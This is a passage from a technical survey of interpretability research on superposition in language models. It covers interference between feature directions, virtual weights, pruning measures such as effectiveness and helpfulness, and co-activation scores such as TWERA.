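The same overlaps can produce very different errors, depending on the decoder. If one feature in the pentagon is active with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. A purely linear decoder has a squared error of 1.5. A ReLU removes the two negative readings, which reduces the error to 0.19. Adding a constant of −0.309 before the ReLU also removes the two small positive readings but lowers the correct reading to 0.691, so the squared error is 0.095, about one-sixteenth of the linear decoder's.

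The error also depends on which features are active together. If two neighbours are active, the ReLU sets the other three readings to zero, and the two correct ones are 31 percent too high. If two features that are not neighbours are active, each gets a reading of only $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, while the absent feature between them gets $0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618$, about three times as much.

The survey by Shi and colleagues works out how much a non-linear decoder can gain in the case of an opposite pair. Let each feature be on (strength 1) with probability $p$, independently of the other. The share of a feature's variance that a ReLU decoder recovers is

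$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 99 percent when $p$ is 1 percent. The best linear decoder recovers 50 percent, however rare the features are. A linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier or regression trained on activations, could therefore give a poor score for a feature that the network can read almost perfectly.

Transformer blocks don't have to read along the directions that earlier blocks wrote. If a block reads feature $i$ along a direction $v_i$, the interference from feature $j$, written along $w_j$, depends on $v_i \cdot w_j$. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, reading the pentagon's features along their writing directions gives a total error of 7.5 times that variance, but the best linear reading directions reduce it to 3 times. A table of angles between features' writing directions can therefore overstate the interference that a later block receives.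 Virtual weights account for both the writing and reading directions because they combine the two matrices.

### Random directions and large features

Toy networks can arrange a handful of features neatly, but a language model may represent many thousands, and random directions give a useful first estimate of their overlap. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average. Two random directions therefore have a typical cosine of

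$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

in either direction. For a width of 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1, their errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 100 active features, the noise in a reading is about 0.16, which is small enough that a threshold can usually separate present features from absent ones.

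Arranging directions carefully can't make their typical overlap much smaller than that of random directions. For 50,000 unit directions in 4,096 dimensions, the lower limit in the survey works out to a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0150, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training could still help by separating the pairs that overlap most, since some of the roughly one billion pairs of random directions would have cosines of around 0.1.

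These estimates assume features of similar strength. A feature of strength $A$ at the typical angle adds about $A/\sqrt d$ to another reading. For a strength of 2,000, that is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{\sqrt{4{,}096}} \approx 31$$

which would swamp a feature of strength 1. It would take four million active features of strength 1 to produce as much noise, because the strengths add up as squares. To keep the error below 0.1, the cosine would have to be below 0.00005, about 300 times smaller than the typical value.

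This doesn't mean that a trained model suffers an error of 31. The estimate assumes a random reading direction, and avoiding one fixed large feature is cheap. A block that reads only along directions perpendicular to it gives up one dimension out of 4,096. A small gain in RMSNorm has almost the same effect if the large feature lies on a single coordinate. With a gain of 0.004, the smallest that Qiu and colleagues found at an outlier coordinate, the error would fall from 31 to about 0.13 while ordinary gains stayed near 1. (RMSNorm's division by the size of the vector also shrinks the other features, but that effect does not depend on angles.)

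### Possible and realised interference

The angle between two features describes possible interference. Realised interference is the error that actually occurs on a set of texts. If the features are independent and average to zero, the mean squared interference in the reading along $v_i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)^2\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$ is the average squared strength of feature $j$ over all tokens, including those where it is zero.

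Consider two features that interfere with the same reading. The first has a cosine of 0.3 with the reading direction and is active with strength 1 on one token in 10,000. The second has a cosine of only 1/64 but is active with strength 2,000 on one token in 1,000. Their mean squared errors are

$$0.3^2 \times 0.0001 = 0.000009 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{2{,}000}{64}\right)^2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.98$$

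A list ranked by cosine would put the first feature far ahead, although the second causes about 100,000 times as much squared error.

An average over all tokens can also mislead, because the second feature causes no error at all on 999 tokens out of 1,000. A massive activation also occurs at only a few tokens, so its direct interference with other readings is confined to those tokens. It does little damage if the model does not use the affected features there. An outlier dimension is large at most tokens and could disturb readings throughout a text, but a block with a learned bias can subtract the constant part. For example, if the coordinate has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2, it adds an average of 0.63 to a reading with a cosine of 1/64. Subtracting that average leaves variation with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

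Measuring realised interference requires the feature directions, the reading directions and the joint statistics of the features. Researchers know all of these in toy networks, but in a language model they have to estimate the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and errors in that estimate affect the measurement.

### Constructive interference

Features in real text are not independent. Suppose that two features always occur together with equal strength and that both have to fit into one dimension. If each has a direction of length $1/\sqrt2$ pointing the same way, the reading for the first is

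$$\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2 = f_1$$

The overlap supplies exactly the missing half of the signal. In this case, removing the interference would make the reading worse.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that networks learn arrangements of this kind. They trained autoencoders on data recording which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, so they knew the true features and their correlations. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" close to the months in which they usually occur. As a result, "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

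For a linear autoencoder, the argument is exact if the correlated features vary along no more than $d$ independent directions. The network can then reconstruct every feature perfectly, and the interference in the reading of feature $i$ is

$$(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,f_i$$

The interference is proportional to the signal. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU and a negative constant can filter it out.

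Networks were more likely to use constructive interference when they had a tight bottleneck or were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In a test with 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, networks with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out interference. Weight decay favours the constructive solution because it requires smaller weights. Filtering requires a direction of roughly unit length for each feature, so the total squared weight is about $n$, the number of features. For the constructive solution, the total is only about $d$, the number of dimensions, which is ten times smaller for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. In the Wikipedia networks, clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and clear again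 at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

Language models also tend to group related features and are usually trained with weight decay, so the explanation is plausible for them too. However, the main experiments use autoencoders that reconstruct their own input. A language model may need to distinguish "December" from "Christmas" to predict the next word, even if the two often occur together. The overlap also helps only when the usual correlations hold. In a passage about December in a country where few people celebrate Christmas, it wrongly raises the reading for "Christmas".

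### How interference changes with width

If the typical squared cosine between features is $1/d$, doubling a model's width $d$ should halve the squared interference between features of fixed strength. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that this helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. The theory is about scaling model size, not the rescaling inside RMSNorm.

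The prediction depends on strong superposition, in which the model represents all the features and accepts overlap between them. Under weak superposition, the model represents only the most common features cleanly and ignores the rest. The loss then comes from the ignored features, and how quickly it falls with width depends on how common they are. Under strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, so it should fall approximately as

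$$L \propto \frac1d$$

Liu and colleagues tested this in toy networks with up to 10,240 features. They used weight decay to produce weak superposition, and a modified form that pulls each feature's vector towards length 1 to produce strong superposition. Under strong superposition, the loss was close to $1/d$ for several quite different distributions of feature frequency, but fell faster than $1/d$ when a few features were far more common than the rest. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, which agrees with the estimate of $k/d$ for the squared noise.

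For real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the rows of the output matrix as feature directions. Across the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly $1/d$. They then fitted the models' losses to

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\,a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ covers the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, though slightly below it.

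The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the fit. Random rows would also have an average squared overlap of about $1/d$, so this measurement doesn't show that training produced a special arrangement. Tokens are only a stand-in for the features inside a model, and the output matrix is only one place where features can interfere. Wider models in these families are also usually deeper, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that the loss due to limited depth probably shrinks at a similar rate. In their survey, Shi and colleagues also describe the link between superposition and language model loss as empirical, with its mechanism not yet established.

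The theory also says little about large features, because their strength can grow with width. In the GPT-2-style models of Kaul and colleagues, the average first-token peak grew about 31-fold between widths of 512 and 2,048. The typical cosine halves over this range, but the estimated error along a random direction rises about 15-fold:

$$\frac{1{,}856}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 82, \qquad \frac{56{,}798}{\sqrt{2{,}048}} \approx 1{,}255$$

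These are raw values for one token, and the other features at that token may have grown too. But they show that a wider model can have less interference between ordinary features and more potential interference from its largest feature.

### The orthogonality penalty

If overlap between features causes interference, pushing their directions apart should make it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They placed an SAE with 65,536 latents after layer 13 of 26, so all the information in the residual stream had to pass through it. During fine-tuning of the SAE, they added a penalty

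$$\lambda \sum_{i>j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

on the overlap between its output directions, estimated at each step from 1,024 random latents. They then fixed those directions and fine-tuned the rest of the model around them on mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, did not differ significantly between penalties.

Miller and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error that an intervention causes. In simplified form, it is proportional to

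$$(n-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $\mu$ is their average squared overlap, $K$ is the number of active features, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their strengths and $\delta$ is the size of the change. The limit grows with the square of the change, so strength matters here as well as angle. It is only a ceiling, however, and it was not tight in their own numerical example. Lowering $\mu$ lowers the largest possible error without guaranteeing a smaller actual one.

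The main test used 12 latents that represented male first names, swapping one for another while the model solved word problems. Testing every ordered pair of names on 30 problems gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 62.2 percent of cases without the penalty and in 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty.

Two further measures compare the model's answers before and after each swap. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each latent is active in the two answers and is zero if the proportions are identical. Less interference should mean higher recall and lower divergence.

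| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Confidence interval for recall | 0.756–0.771 | 0.739–0.750 | 0.723–0.735 | 0.766–0.779 |
| Average divergence | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Confidence interval for divergence | 0.219–0.225 | 0.252–0.257 | 0.232–0.239 | 0.211–0.217 |

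The strongest penalty gave the best result on both measures, but the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty. Overlap between the directions fell steadily as the penalty increased, so overlap alone can't explain these scores. Miller and colleagues describe the improvement at the strongest penalty as significant on both measures. The divergence intervals are clearly separate, but the recall intervals overlap. This doesn't rule out a real difference, though a gain of 0.010 is small either way. The intervals come from resampling the test cases and do not cover variation between training runs.

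Both measures are also imperfect. Recall drops if the model rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Divergence depends on the SAE's latents, which differ between penalties, and it can't detect a change that the SAE fails to represent. The task is a lenient test, because changing a person's name should not affect the arithmetic. The experiment changes the model to suit a new set of directions, so it shows that less overlap can help interventions but doesn't measure how much interference the original model had.

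### Interference shared between models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) asked whether overlap predicts the effect of one feature on another in existing models. They used SAEs for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small and defined interference as the cosine between two latents' directions. They chose pairs of latents with dissimilar descriptions to find overlaps that meaning doesn't obviously explain. They then strengthened one latent in each pair and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards tokens associated with the other.

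The shift was larger for pairs with higher cosines, even after controlling for similarity of meaning. This is direct evidence that overlap between directions can affect a model's output. But changing the activations along gradients instead of SAE directions produced effects that were about ten times as large and almost unrelated to the cosine. The cosine predicts the effects of changes along the two measured directions much better than the effects of other changes to the same model.

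Gong and colleagues next tested overlapping pairs that the two small models shared on three larger models. They added text associated with one feature to the prompt and counted how often tokens of the target type rose into the 30 most likely predictions. The table gives these success rates as percentages for the three target types in their main comparison.

| Target type | Larger model | High overlap | Low overlap | Random text |
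|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
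| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

High-overlap text did better than random text in all nine rows, by 0.2 to 6 percentage points, but low-overlap text did better than high-overlap text in two of them. For several other target types, Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer. Results in the small models were also inconsistent. In Pythia-70M, the high-overlap text for science succeeded 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for random text.

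Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is not random. The size of the overlaps supports this for the small models, where many of the pairs they examined had cosines above 0.4, about 11 times the typical value for random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Different models may share a pattern of overlaps because they train on similar text. If so, some of these overlaps may be constructive interference between features that are correlated in ways their descriptions don't show.

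Gong and colleagues looked for such hidden links by asking two language models to judge 459,229 shared pairs. At least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7 percent of them. In a stricter test, one of the models had to choose which was more related, a high-overlap pair or a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the high-overlap pair 64.3 percent of the time (confidence interval 62.8 to 65.8 percent), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the overlap therefore seems to reflect real relationships, although the judges were language models and may share the same associations.

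The SAEs could also have created some of the overlap. In the earlier example, an SAE splits one large signal into two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which have a cosine of 0.28 only because both contain the large direction. Removing the largest shared direction before computing the cosines would show how much of the overlap between unrelated features comes from a few large ones.

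## Which connections between features are interference in a trained model?

Interference weights are connections between features that have no useful effect on a model's predictions. Some of the largest connections do nothing or make predictions worse, so size alone doesn't identify interference. In a tiny transformer, researchers could remove 70 percent of the connections with almost no harm to its predictions, even though nearly half of all connections helped slightly on average. The same measurements take too much computation in large models, so researchers instead estimate a connection's importance from how often its two features are active together.

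### Why a narrow stream creates unwanted connections

A virtual weight is the dot product $V_{ij} = v_i \cdot w_j$ between the direction $w_j$ along which feature $j$ is written and the direction $v_i$ along which a later component $i$ reads. Each unit of activation in $j$ adds $V_{ij}$ to what $i$ reads. Without normalisation, this weight is the same for every text, so a full table of virtual weights would describe a model's direct connections on every prompt.

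*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) extended this idea to feed-forward blocks. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates a feed-forward block with only a few features active at a time. The effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a fixed virtual weight. The virtual weights alone can suggest what a feature detects. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Eastern European surnames.

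A model's virtual weights are not independent of each other. If 4,096 features connect to 4,096 outputs through a stream of width 256, there are 16.8 million virtual weights, but the two matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers. Setting the useful weights therefore constrains the values of the others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition.

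Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose that each feature should pass through with a weight of 1 and leave the others alone. Two dimensions can't do this, and the most symmetrical compromise is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & 2/3 & -1/3 \\ -1/3 & -1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A ReLU removes the negative readings when only one feature is active, but when two are active, each reduces the other's reading from 2/3 to 1/3. Shrinking a weight between features that never occur together would therefore do little to lower the training loss.

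### The 2025 toy study

Olah and colleagues trained a network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 percent of the time. The network has 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are useful. They proposed two definitions of interference in such a network.

One definition of interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, which is the weight the model would learn if it could train every connection separately. In the three-feature example, the ideal weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so all nine weights contain an interference of −1/3, including the useful ones.

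Under the other definition, a weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The diagonal weights in the example are entirely real under this definition. Olah and colleagues mostly use the loss definition, and stress that the two definitions are different.

They then trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In another experiment, they split the features into two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never active together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative, which would be expected if training mainly limits the weights between features that are active together.

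The real weights are easy to pick out in the copying network but harder to pick out in language models. Olah and colleagues had already seen this in a one-layer language model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had real weights and apparent interference weights of similar size. To reproduce this overlap, they trained a network with 16 dimensions to imitate a sparse, random pattern of connections among 128 features. No size threshold could separate the real weights from the interference weights in that network.

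Removing every weight in turn is impractical in a large model, so they compared four cheap measures with the effect on the loss:

- the size of the virtual weight
- expected attribution, the weight's average effect on its target
- target-weighted attribution, which counts that effect more when the target is strongly active
- frequency, or how often the weight has any effect.

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results were much more promising when they judged a measure by how much of the real weights' total effect on the loss it captured, rather than by how many real weights it found, so the real weights that the measures missed were probably minor. They describe all of this as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting.

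### A one-layer model with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss definition to a transformer they had trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The model has one layer, a width of 256, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters, with no normalisation layers or biases. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the model's feed-forward block.

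They rewrote the model as a set of virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores (logits). The table lists the six families of weights. The counts follow from 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 features, 4,096 logits and four heads.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Direct | 21.0 million |
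| Feature | Logit | Direct | 16.8 million |
| Token or position | Logit | Through a head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | Queries and keys | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions, as long as it includes a correction for the transcoder's errors.

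### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula uses variance because adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. It is also known as a Fisher estimate, after the matrix that appears in its derivation.

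For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

Suppose the source token makes up one thousandth of the text. A weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of 30 percent has an effectiveness of 0.00042. A weight of 4 to a continuation with a probability of 0.001 percent has an effectiveness of 0.00000008. The second weight is twice as large but about 5,000 times less effective, because the model assigns its target such a low probability.

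Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for a useful weight and negative for a harmful one. For a weight to logit $j$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 when $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A positive weight earns the second term when its target really does come next, and pays a small cost through the first term whenever its source is active.

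### "IN" and "utions"

The main example in the study is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feed-forward path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. For this weight, the second term in the helpfulness formula is always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight can only raise the loss. It raises the loss very little, however, because other paths push "utions" down so far that the model gives it almost no probability. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts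 "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few are also plausible endings in capitals.

The gradient helps explain why training leaves such a weight in place. The gradient that lowers a wrong continuation's score is proportional to the probability the model gives that continuation, which is close to zero here. Shrinking the weight would also require moving the directions for "IN" or "utions", which thousands of other connections use.

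Turner and colleagues attribute the weight to superposition. They argue that it should not be large if each virtual weight were trained directly. This is plausible, but they did not train such a model for comparison. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so some harmful weights might have shrunk with more training.

### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

For some features, the raw virtual weights are a good guide. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest output weights promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are also among its most helpful, so sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes which weights come out on top.

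Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these weights lower but doesn't remove all the interference, because some harmful weights are as effective as many of the helpful ones.

Raw weights can be misleading about a feature's inputs, as with one feature that responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but those positions also affect it through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The weight from the line-break token is small, while other whitespace tokens have large negative weights. Turner and colleagues found that, in code, the feature receives similar input through attention at line breaks and at other whitespace tokens. The negative weights cancel this input at the other whitespace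 tokens, so the feature is active mainly at line breaks. The effectiveness ranking puts these negative weights near the top.

To see whether the pattern holds across the model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. Ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

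### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. Losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats raises perplexity by about 1 percent, and 0.070 nats raises it by about 7 percent. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. But even with the effectiveness ranking, performance dropped sharply when only 1 percent of the weights were left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

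They also measured helpfulness in a random sample of 7,765 weights. Mean helpfulness was positive for 47.6 percent of them, about 13 percent had no effect, and the remaining 39 percent or so were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but the share of weights that clearly help is still in the tens of percent.

Most of the helpful weights have little effect on the loss. If 47.6 percent of all weights are helpful, keeping only 30 percent must remove helpful weights that make up at least 17.6 percent of the total, but the loss rises by only 0.011. Turner and colleagues estimate from the sample that 2.43 percent of the weights would preserve 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 percent would preserve 99 percent. The 2.43 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The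 estimate depends on only about 190 of the sampled weights, and no one has built and tested the reduced model.

In the sample, the harmful weights' combined effect on the loss was about 8 percent as large as that of the helpful weights. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harmful effect would be roughly 0.5 nats, compared with a total loss of 3.38. But the same calculation gives 6.1 nats for the helpful weights, which is more than the 4.94 nats that the whole model gains over random guessing. These sums are therefore only a rough guide to how much interference raises the loss.

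### Limits of the one-layer study

Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its effect has to be averaged over many tokens. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate the averages in their samples. Weights that feed a logit directly have a formula that takes little compute, but they make up little more than a third of the total.

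The features are also imperfect. Several transcoder features respond to more than one thing, and the attention heads probably do too. A weight from such a feature could be useful for one meaning and harmful for another, and averaging would obscure the difference. The "IN" example avoids this problem because it uses tokens and logits, which need no transcoder. Turner and colleagues suspect that ranking the weights better would not produce a much smaller model, and that progress depends on finding a different set of features.

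Removing many weights together can have effects that the individual measurements don't predict. Two weights that cancel each other may both look important when removed alone, like the paired latents of a sparse autoencoder. If two weights are redundant, either may look useless as long as the other remains. These removals are also possible only in the expanded model, because no edit to the original parameters changes just one virtual weight.

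Both scores measure a weight's effect on text like the training data. A weight that never matters on such text could still matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced.

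For large features, the main limitation is that the model has no normalisation. Turner and colleagues could treat each virtual weight as a fixed number only because nothing divides the residual stream before each block. In a model with RMSNorm, a weight's effect also depends on the divisor, so a massive activation can weaken every other connection at its token. No virtual weight represents this rescaling, so the study cannot show the interference it causes. The study also doesn't report whether the model has outlier dimensions or massive activations. Unlike a raw virtual weight, effectiveness does account for a feature's strength, because it depends on the square of the source's activation.

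### Co-activation measures in larger models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) studied an 18-layer model and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and so tens of trillions of possible connections between them.

Many large connections in the 18-layer model seem never to operate. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features, using about 150 million tokens to check which ones joined features that were ever active together. They found that even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never were. They regard this as suggestive of interference but not proof, since a larger sample of text might show those connections operating.

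To filter out such connections, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity. If $a_i$ is the activation of the source and $a_j$ that of the target, expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

This is the average contribution of the source to the target, counting only tokens where the target is active. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

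$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Both are zero for features that are never active together, even if the virtual weight between them is large. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the features connected by the largest raw weights were unrelated, while most of those ranked highest by TWERA made sense.

TWERA can also rank a very small virtual weight above a much larger one. The fraction in its formula is the average activation of the source, weighted by the activation of the target. A virtual weight of 0.02 gets a TWERA of 1 if that average is 50, while a virtual weight of 0.5 gets only 0.25 if the average is 0.5. A source that is large at nearly every token would score highly with many targets, even if it only added a constant to each. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that using these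 averages makes the results depend on the choice of texts.

Inhibition is a more basic problem. If a source always prevents its target from activating, the two are never active together, so both measures score the connection zero. The one-layer study avoids this by calculating whether the target would have activated without the weight. For other connections, Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness and expected attribution were quite similar, which gives some support for using whichever measure needs less compute in larger models.

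Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, tested whether TWERA helps predict what a feature does. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

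| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its top connections by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but even the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. With only ten groups, the differences may not be reliable.

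### Alternatives to co-activation

Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid co-activation statistics by keeping only virtual weights that are far larger than the rest. They use these weights to find tokens that might activate a feature, then run the tokens through the model and keep those that do. This check should remove many interference weights on the input side. They don't check the tokens a feature promotes this way, so even the largest output weights could be interference. In the one-layer study, the French feature had its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens.

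Another approach is to train models with few connections. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes models whose weights are mostly zero. Turner and colleagues say these models trade capability for interpretability, and that the trade-off improves as the models get larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that most single weights in such models have a simple explanation, unlike those in ordinary models. For example, one neuron that detects numbers has nine non-zero input weights, several of which respond to numbers with a particular number of digits. But Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits extracted from weight-sparse models can misrepresent what the models compute.
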